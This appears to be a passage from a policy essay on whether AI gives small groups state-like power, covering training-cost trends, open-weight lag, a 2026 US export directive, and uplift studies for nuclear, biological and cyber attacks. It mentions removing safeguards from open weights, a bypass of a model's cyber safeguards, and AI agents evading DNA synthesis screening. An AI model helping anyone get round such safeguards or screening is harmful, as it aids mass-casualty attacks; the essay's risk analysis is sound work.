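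Distillation can make it cheaper still. A developer has a strong model answer many questions and then trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model needs less computation because it learns from examples that somebody else paid to produce, rather than finding good answers by trial and error. The developer needs access to the strong model but not to its weights, so a company that keeps its weights on its own servers can still lose part of their value through the answers it sells. The July letter defends distillation as a legitimate and widely used technique, and argues that courts and contracts should deal with companies that misuse it. Distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead, because a model that learns only from another model's answers has little basis for surpassing it.

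Epoch AI's published scores and compute estimates show the combined effect of distillation and better methods. Its Epoch Capabilities Index merges the results of many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 after a training run of roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, and Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the reduction came from distillation and how much from better methods. But even if the GPT-5 figure were three times too high, Kimi K2.5 would have needed only about a quarter as much compute as GPT-5.

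### How many years until training is affordable

If the cost of a capability starts at *C*₀ and falls by a factor *r* each year, it is *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ after *t* years. The time until it reaches a lower cost *C*₁ is therefore

*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *C*₁) / ln(*r*).

Suppose a model costs $500 million to train today. A small organization might be able to raise $1 million, which is 500 times less, and a determined individual $10,000, which is 50,000 times less. If the training cost falls by a factor of *r* = 3 each year, the organization waits ln(500) / ln(3) = 5.7 years and the individual 9.8 years. If *r* is 10, they wait 2.7 and 4.7 years.

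Measured rates are in roughly the same range. The lowest is the factor of 2.7 from data, recipes and chip prices. The others come from *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025), which used the largest collection of prices so far and found that the price of a given test result falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
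|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | Training, from Patel and Han with chip prices in Gomes | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| 3 times | Illustration | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 5 times | Running a model, Thompson's lower figure | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 times | Running a model, Thompson's higher figure | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Thompson's rates measure what customers pay to use models, not what developers pay to train them. Those prices also fall when competition leads sellers to accept smaller profits, which doesn't make training cheaper. The 2.7 figure, however, excludes distillation and the later stages of training. Training costs probably fall by a factor of between 2.7 and 5 each year, so a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $1 million four to six years later.

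Some published rates are much higher. Gomes cites a 280-fold fall in the price of answers as good as GPT-3.5's between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year, and estimates from Epoch AI that range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. These are prices per fragment of text. Newer models often write far more text before they answer, so the price of a whole task falls more slowly. Thompson's rates cover whole tests, so they are the better guide.

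Progress may also have sped up in 2026. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about 14 percent a year after it.

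This measures progress at one leading company and doesn't directly measure how long others take to follow. The implications for them depend on the cause. If OpenAI is getting more out of each chip, *r* has gone up, and everyone else's wait will shorten once the methods spread. If OpenAI is mainly using more chips, *r* is unchanged and poorer developers are falling further behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

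In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied its accumulated research and previously unusable computing power all at once. The slope would then be steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten again. Less than a year of data from one company is too little to rule this out.

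Pretraining loss also misses part of what makes a model useful. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve with an article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Better reinforcement learning could therefore lower the cost of reaching a given ability a good deal without changing the curve.

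### How long the wait has actually been

The formula assumes that the group has to train the model itself. If a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model after a time *L*, the wait is the shorter of *t* and *L*. If the release comes four months after the capability first appeared, the organization with $1 million waits four months instead of four to six years, and the individual with $10,000 also waits four months. Neither pays for training. The rate *r* no longer affects when they get the weights, but it still affects what they pay to run the model.

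Several groups have measured *L* as the time since the best closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists most of the recent results. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a result from the British government's AI Security Institute.

| Published | What was compared | Lag | Measured by |
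|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Models that fit on one gaming chip | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber ability | 4 to 7 months | AI Security Institute |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
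| October 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

The row for gaming chips matters most for individuals. According to a copy of Epoch AI's page in the Longterm Wiki, a single top gaming chip, which costs less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The estimate is more than a year old, and the strongest open-weight models have since grown far beyond what one such chip can hold.

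The lag has changed less than some people expected. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, told the US Commerce Department that rising costs and secrecy might make open-weight models fall further behind. An older Epoch AI estimate had put the lag at 5 to 22 months. It was about three months in October 2025 and later four, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. Withers may yet be right, but costs have risen enormously since he wrote, and the lag is still measured in months.

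All these figures probably understate the full diffusion lag. They measure from when a closed model appears in public, but companies have stronger models before then. OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss, for example, included an internal model. Someone who has a model's weights may also be unable to run them.

### What stays scarce

Kimi K3 is 70 times as large as the largest models that Epoch AI counted as fitting on a gaming chip. Operators can compress weights to half a byte per number with some loss of quality, which would bring Kimi K3 down to 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them. Three ordinary eight-chip servers would hold the weights and leave memory for running the model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips in the tens of thousands of dollars each. At $30,000 each, the 24 chips would cost $720,000. Renting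 them at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use.

A small company could pay that, and anyone could afford to run the model for an afternoon. Thompson measured the price of running a model of fixed ability, so the formula applies directly. If that price keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a $420,000 bill will fall to $10,000 in 1.6 to 2.3 years. The need for chips delays an individual who wants to run a strong open-weight model all year, but for much less time than it delays someone who wants to train one.

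Running many copies takes far more hardware. The Chinese data centre at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could run more than 3,000 times as many copies as those three servers, and Colossus 2 about 47,000 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of what the leading companies can do depends on this amount of computation, which no one gets by copying a file. Epoch AI also found that demand for AI-written text seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If that continues, renting chips could become more expensive, and the price of running a model would fall more slowly than Thompson's rates suggest.

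How much protection the need for computing power gives depends on the task. If one good answer from a model is enough to cause great harm, a group needs very little computing power. If the harm takes thousands of agents working for weeks, computing power still limits who can cause it, much as it limits who can train a frontier model.

Companies can also guard their weights, and CNAS (2024) noted that closed developers were investing vast resources in preventing theft. Guarding a file is in one way harder than guarding uranium, because one successful theft makes the weights permanently available to everyone. But a company only has to protect its lead until open-weight models catch up, which currently takes four to seven months. After that, a thief gains little. Good security therefore preserves the barrier around the newest models, but for no longer than this lag.

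The best models keep improving while others catch up. If the best models improve at a speed *g* and others follow with a lag *L*, the distance between them is *g* × *L*. If the speed doubled, the distance would double too, even if the lag stayed at four months. A large enough distance can prevent equalization, because a defender who always has the better model may find and repair weaknesses before an attacker can use them. Orwell made the same reservation when he wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it.

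The defender's lead helps only where a better model can supply a defence. It can for software, because owners can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, provided they install the fix in time. Some other kinds of attack may have no good defence, no matter how capable the defender's model is. The danger from those attacks begins when the necessary ability first becomes available to attackers, however far ahead the best models are by then.

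### The June 2026 directive

The United States has tried once to put a barrier around particular models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States (Fortune, 2026). According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers.

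The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit what Fable 5 will do on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had not received a detailed written explanation. Its older models stayed available.

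The directive lasted 18 days. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Fortune (2026) later reported Lutnick as saying that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to make sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

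A government can thus cut off access to a model completely and almost at once, which it cannot do with a stock of uranium in another country. But this worked because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled. If it had published them, the same order would have stopped only the company's own service. The order was also much broader than its purpose required, since it was meant to stop foreigners from misusing two models but ended up denying them to every American customer as well.

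The directive could not have held foreigners back for long in any case. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 34 days after the directive. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose, and one independent index ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and an OpenAI model. Fable 5 was still clearly better, and companies tend to choose tests that favour their own products. But if the directive had lasted into the autumn, foreigners would have had a downloadable model not much weaker than the one they could not use.

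Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Khawam thinks such controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Because a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, governments would have to apply the controls before publication.

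### The dispute over open weights

Whether governments should restrict the publication of model weights became a major dispute in 2026. The industry letter of 24 July is the broadest statement against restrictions. Its signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, though not Anthropic. They argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find and repair weaknesses. They add that closed models are not inherently safe because they can be stolen or misused.

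The argument about defenders is the most relevant one here, and it is a good one for software. It is weaker for harms that a model cannot help defend against, and the letter does not discuss how to tell which harms those are. The point about theft supports openness less than the signatories suggest. If stealing a closed model is dangerous because it gives strangers the weights, publishing the weights is certain to do the same. Many of the signatories also have money at stake, because they sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models.

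Brookings published a similar argument that policies holding back American open-weight developers are the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is more cautious. It points out that openness usually makes ordinary software safer because outsiders find and report its flaws, but anyone who downloads an AI model can easily remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

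Gomes argues that restrictions may move the danger instead of reducing it. Most countries cannot train frontier models, so they would turn to smuggled chips, unsupervised services or foreign suppliers that nobody audits. His evidence is a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months, and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but a restriction would have to be judged on whether a violent group would have found an equally good model if nobody had published one, which the examples don't show.

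Several writers propose rules short of a ban. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety tests of every model regardless of its origin. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers. Both approaches place the decision before publication, the only time it can have much effect. Their weakness is that a test shows what people can do with a model on the day of the test, but users keep improving published weights for years.

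American law may limit the government's power to stop the release of model weights. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include protections for free speech in case they do. The government's attempt to suppress Howard Morland's article in 1979 raised a similar question, but several outsiders had worked out Morland's secret for themselves. The government has a stronger argument with weights because nobody can work them out by reasoning alone, so blocking a release would keep that capability from the public until another developer trained and published a comparable model.

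That other developer may well be abroad. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights. The difficulty is that the models that set the lag in 2026 came mainly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. An American ban would keep American developers from publishing and could punish American users, but a group in another country could still download Chinese weights.

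China's government has more power over the lag and may use it. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list that would add 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit some exports and require permission for others, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) lists the highest-ranked models among the draft's targets. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that Beijing could be turning away from its long support for open weights.

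AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft would cover models containing restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but would exempt foreigners who only send questions to a model in China. The American directive did roughly the opposite. It restricted access to models that Anthropic could switch off at any time, while the rule Washington issued in November dropped model weights from its export controls. If the aim is to keep a capability scarce, the Chinese draft targets the right thing, the weights, because people can copy them.

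A Chinese ban would lengthen the lag, but probably not to the four to six years the formula gives for a group with $1 million. American companies also publish weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, a level the company's closed o3-mini had passed about six months earlier. Developers outside China might publish less often or hold back their best work, but a lag of one or two years seems more likely than one of five.

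A ban would also come too late for models that are already public. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of cyber ability. Its weights were already available while the Chinese government was considering a ban on exporting AI tools that write malicious code, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). People who have downloaded GLM-5.3 will be able to keep using it whatever the final ban covers.

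## What a small group gains from a capable model

A small group can get a capable model, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones within about half a year. The conclusion that AI will give small groups and individuals power comparable to a state's also depends on whether the model lets such a group do serious harm, and whether the ability to do harm gives the group power over a state.

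Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between having a weapon, using it well, and achieving something with it. A November 2024 commentary from Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, notes that AI tools are cheap and open enough for non-state groups to turn into weapons, and concludes that this disrupts the traditional balance of power between states and such groups. But a group that has a weapon may not be able to use it well, and even one that does great damage may not get anything it wants.

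### Harm and bargaining power

Suppose that twenty people with no territory and no demands could kill ten thousand people in a large country, but only once. Afterwards, the country would still have its army, police and allies, while the group would have used up its weapon and would face a manhunt. The state could coerce or punish the group at least as much as before, so the attack would not have narrowed the gap in power between them. For example, al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, and lost its refuge in Afghanistan within months.

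Gallois's calculation, slightly extended, shows what the twenty people lack. Let *D* be the damage they could do and *C* the cost to the state of giving them what they want. Let *q*₁ be the probability that they attack if the state refuses, and *q*₀ the probability that they attack if it gives in. Giving in makes sense only if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *D* > *C*.

Suppose an attack would cost $100 billion, and the probability that the group attacks is 50 percent after a refusal and 10 percent after a concession. The state should then be willing to concede up to $40 billion. If the probability is 50 percent either way, a concession is worth nothing to the state, however many people the group could kill. Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring on Armageddon, was close to this case. In Gallois's Danish example, *q*₀ is practically zero, because Denmark would have no reason to fire on a country that left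 it alone.

A threat also has to be believable, and the group has to survive making it. Denmark could hide its submarine while its diplomats negotiated in public. A secret group has to prove what it can do to the government that is hunting it, and each proof gives the police evidence. If it can strike only once, it has nothing to threaten with afterward.

The group does have one advantage over Denmark. It has no cities to lose, so a state can't deter it by threatening retaliation. That makes the state less safe even if the group gains no control over what the state does. But groups that hold territory, have political aims and employ negotiators could demand an end to a bombing campaign and keep their side of the bargain. If AI puts any non-state groups on an equal footing with states, it will probably be groups like these, which already resemble small states.

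The first claim can therefore be true even if the second is false, and the first is alarming by itself. In Bostrom's terms, AI could raise *a*, the share of would-be mass murderers who are able to act, without giving any of them bargaining power. How much it raises *a* depends on what an attack needs besides knowledge.

### Nuclear weapons: knowledge without material

An AI model can explain things, write software and suggest why a machine keeps breaking, but it can't supply uranium. So most of the concern about AI and nuclear proliferation is about governments that could produce fissile material and want to hide it.

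*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a race between technologies that help a country build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. (This is David Allison, a political scientist at Yale, not Graham Allison, who made the terrorism forecasts.) Allison and Herzog think language models may replace some of the skilled people a secret programme needs, including people with tacit knowledge. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models better at science in general, so this help would arrive without anyone intending it. Satellites, sensors and software that spots odd patterns in trade are improving too, but governments tend to adopt such tools in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991.

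Allison and Herzog express the balance as an index, the difference between the ability to evade detection, *P*, and the ability to detect, *D*:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*).

They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so *P* − *D* is −30, because they believe detectors are well ahead today. *P* then follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off, while *D* rises in steps. They say the numbers are not measurements and the model is not meant to predict anything.

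Whether *P* ever overtakes detection depends on the ceiling of the S-curve. Suppose, for illustration, that *P* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/20 − 1) × e^(−*t*/2)), where *K* is the ceiling and *t* is in years. If *K* is 100, *P* overtakes a detection level of 50 after 2.8 years. Raising detection to 70 delays this to 4.5 years. If *K* is 45, *P* never reaches either level. Whatever AI cannot replace keeps the ceiling low, which for a nuclear programme means buildings, uranium, electricity and a workforce. If Kemp is right that a small centrifuge plant fits in a cafeteria, these requirements need not be conspicuous, and the ceiling may be fairly high for a state.

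Montgomery argues that governments may struggle to use new technologies in nuclear programmes, as Khan's customers struggled with centrifuges. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so common that every country will already have people who are good with it. They compare these people to the hobby drone racers who became the core of Ukraine's drone forces. Their reply is reasonable when it comes to using the software, but it doesn't show that software can teach a team to run a centrifuge cascade, and no experiment has tested this.

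Private groups mainly lacked time. Recent state projects took 17 years on average. If AI cut that by two thirds, a group as capable as those states would still need almost six years, longer than either Aum or al-Qaeda had.

AI could matter more to a group that stole its material. Bunn gave such a group a 40 percent chance of turning the material into a working bomb. If AI doubled that to 80 percent and his other inputs stayed the same, the ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism would rise from 29 to 51 percent. Some of his inputs looked high, so the relative increase is more informative than the percentages themselves. Halving the chance that a group obtains the material would cancel the increase, and guarding the material becomes more important as AI gets better at supplying knowledge.

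One large experiment includes the nuclear case. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured uplift, or how much more people can do with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The team, mostly from Amazon, recruited 527 people with little training in the relevant science and asked them to write attack plans. Some used an unreleased frontier model from the start, some worked without it, and some wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise the plan. Sixty-seven specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

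The team counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. By that standard, the model gave material uplift in the radiological exercise, which concerned spreading radioactive contamination without a nuclear explosion, but not in the nuclear, biological or chemical exercises. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

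The nuclear exercise was about obtaining and moving material, so it provides little evidence about how much a model could help someone make it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists could only estimate what would have worked. The repair is also less reliable for models with open weights, because users can remove such safeguards.

### Biology: trials with novices

Disease-causing organisms grow and reproduce, so biology has no counterpart to the enrichment plant. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the need for skill has been the main reassurance. Specialists who rated the model-assisted biological plans for Gupta and colleagues judged that 19 percent contained expert-level instruction, but they put the average chance that such a plan would cause mass casualties at only 2.6 percent.

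Language models have made novices much better at biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had by early 2025 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

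In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use language models.

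Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, against five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), though the difference just missed statistical significance, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

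The trial is stronger evidence against a dramatic effect of the 2025 models than against a moderate one. So few people finished that a doubling from five successes to ten would not have been statistically significant either. Most of the participants' difficulty seems to have come from the work itself, though some came from the models.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and chat logs. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) looks at one task in which people had to choose materials on a computer before doing the work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the rest failed for lack of manual skill. But 27 had used the wrong materials and four more the wrong method, often on a model's advice.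 That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice, and 41 percent had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This is a generous estimate, since those who chose correctly may also have been better experimenters. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Nobody has repeated the full trial with those models, so the best laboratory evidence is about systems more than a year old.

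| What participants did | Models | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved biology problems on a computer | Several | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | Zhang |
| Worked in a laboratory for eight weeks | Mid-2025 | 5.2 percent finished with AI, 6.6 percent without | Hong and colleagues |
| Wrote plans for biological attacks | Unreleased model | No material uplift | Gupta and colleagues |

Jia, Bostock and Mak, another group from SecureBio, think laboratory inexperience was always a weak defence. Their paper, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, divides laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Handling basic equipment takes days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one. Following a written procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years. They argue that people who find tacit knowledge reassuring are thinking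 of diagnosis, while the simplest forms of misuse require only the first two skills.

The Active Site results partly fit this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, which was the goal. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk took about five years to reproduce an anthrax weapon with expert help, but its aim was to manufacture at scale, which needs far more judgement than a small experiment. Tacit knowledge is therefore probably a strong barrier to a large biological arsenal and a weaker one to a single small attack. AI models have started to supply some of this knowledge by helping to diagnose failures. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND, finds that recent models have improved most on the hard tasks thought to matter for real risks.

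Trials with novices may also test the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university training could gain more, since they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now operate specialized biological design software, so novices can use it and experts can test many more designs. Aum had biochemists and genetic engineers, so a trial of undergraduates is weak evidence of what a group like that could do with a 2026 model.

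It is also unclear how much a larger uplift in a trial would raise the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently think that much of the risk depends on things other than a novice's laboratory skill, such as accidents, trained people or how few people want to start an epidemic.

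An epidemic would be a poor bargaining tool, because whoever released a contagious disease could not stop it spreading or keep it away from their own supporters. The gap between the harm a small group could do and the power it would gain is therefore widest in biology, where it might kill more people than most armies could and still be no more able to dictate terms than before.

### Screening DNA orders

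Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many biosecurity specialists see this screening as the best place to stop an attacker whom AI has helped with everything else.

DNA synthesis does well as a chokepoint on detection, because the supplier sees each order before shipping it. It does worse on the other tests. Dangerous organisms also exist in nature and in laboratory collections, so not every route starts with an order. Benchtop machines can replace the supplier for some purposes, and synthesis is cheap and available from many companies. Once someone has a living organism, it copies itself, which makes it more like model weights than uranium in this respect.

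Buyers can also avoid screening unless the law requires it of every supplier. Even if nine companies in ten screen perfectly, a buyer can go to the tenth. Malaysia and South Africa mattered to the Khan network for much the same reason, because controls were stricter elsewhere.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert on tasks that included evading synthesis screening, and that frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. A novice might not be able to follow that guidance, and can't try if the supplier refuses to sell the DNA. Screening is most useful against people with poor skills and no other source, who are also the people AI helps most. It does little against a trained microbiologist with access to a pathogen collection. Its usefulness against the first group justifies requiring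 it by law, but it can't be as effective a barrier as fissile material was.

### Cyber attacks: no material at all

An attack on a computer network requires a computer, a connection and knowledge, and AI can supply much of the knowledge. Chips are the only physical things left to control for such an attack, and a group needs few of them to run a model that someone else has trained.

Misuse by both states and criminals is well documented. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes how APT42, a hacking group backed by Iran's government, used language models to translate and polish deceptive emails for particular targets. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its models to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Three months later it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had attacked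 about thirty organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work, and succeeded in a small number of cases. All these users relied on an ordinary commercial service or something like it, and Anthropic was able to close the accounts, which it could not have done with open weights.

Cyber crime is the only domain where hurting people reliably gives the attacker bargaining power. A company that pays a ransom usually expects to get its data back, so *q*₀ is much lower than *q*₁, and the criminal can make the same offer to the next victim. He can also avoid prosecution if he lives in a country that will not extradite him.

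This is less certain to work against a state. In April 2022, before language models could have helped much, Conti, a criminal gang with no territory, crippled several ministries in Costa Rica and demanded $10 million, later $20 million. The president declared a national emergency and the country was worse off for months, but the government refused to pay. Conti broke up soon afterwards. One case proves little, and a richer target with more to lose might have paid.

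Better models help both sides, and the outcome depends on who finds the flaws first. Suppose a program has *F* unknown flaws. If an attacker's model finds each flaw with probability *a*, and the defender has already found and fixed each with probability *d*, the attacker is left with about *F* × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable flaws. With 100 flaws, *a* at 10 percent and *d* at 90 percent, the attacker has about one left, which is enough for an attack. If *d* rises to 99 percent, the attacker has about a one in ten chance of having any. The formula assumes the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender with a lead of several months does better than the formula implies.

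But *d* counts flaws that owners have fixed, and finding a flaw is easier than fixing it. A software company may publish a repair within days, but a hospital or water utility may take years to install it on old equipment. The defender's better model therefore protects large technology companies first and small public bodies last. AI may give criminals a greater advantage over badly defended institutions while putting the strongest states and firms further ahead than ever.

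### Who expects power to move downward

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a project on the subject in August 2025. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls the risk that malicious non-state groups will get AI relatively underexplored, and says that diplomats have mostly reduced it to the diversion of autonomous weapons. The paper's two case studies are modified commercial drones and the misuse of open language models, which it separates because drones depend on hardware and language models depend on data and computing power. The institute was more worried by November 2026, when Lopez Conte's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (2026) examined what she describes as growing risks from open models in these groups' hands, and why policy has not kept pace.

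The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by researchers led by Stephen Casper, looks more closely at how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. That improves on most forecasts of nuclear terrorism, which Mueller criticized because nothing could prove them wrong. But no one can check the predictions until an attack happens, so a decade without one would leave the central worry as untested as Allison's.

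*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the danger into the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the severity of a success. It concludes that more wars among lesser powers would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI spreads, particularly in biology. It expresses more confidence about the chance of success than about the other two factors. Because the three multiply, a 30 percent rise in each would increase expected harm by a factor of 2.2. Like the work at UNIDIR and the Belfer Center, the paper addresses harm but does not argue that a group could use that harm to make a state give way.

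Many terrorism specialists doubt that AI will even cause the harm people fear. An article in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists have always preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) accordingly argues that AI companies should take help with conventional attacks as seriously as help with chemical or biological ones.

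Terrorist groups do prefer simple tools, as Aum's turn to nerve gas illustrates. But that preference depends on which tools are simple at the time, and a model that made a difficult weapon easy would change what counts as reliable. According to the September 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, officials before September 11 were so preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda, despite repeated CIA warnings. Past exaggeration about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the next warning is false.

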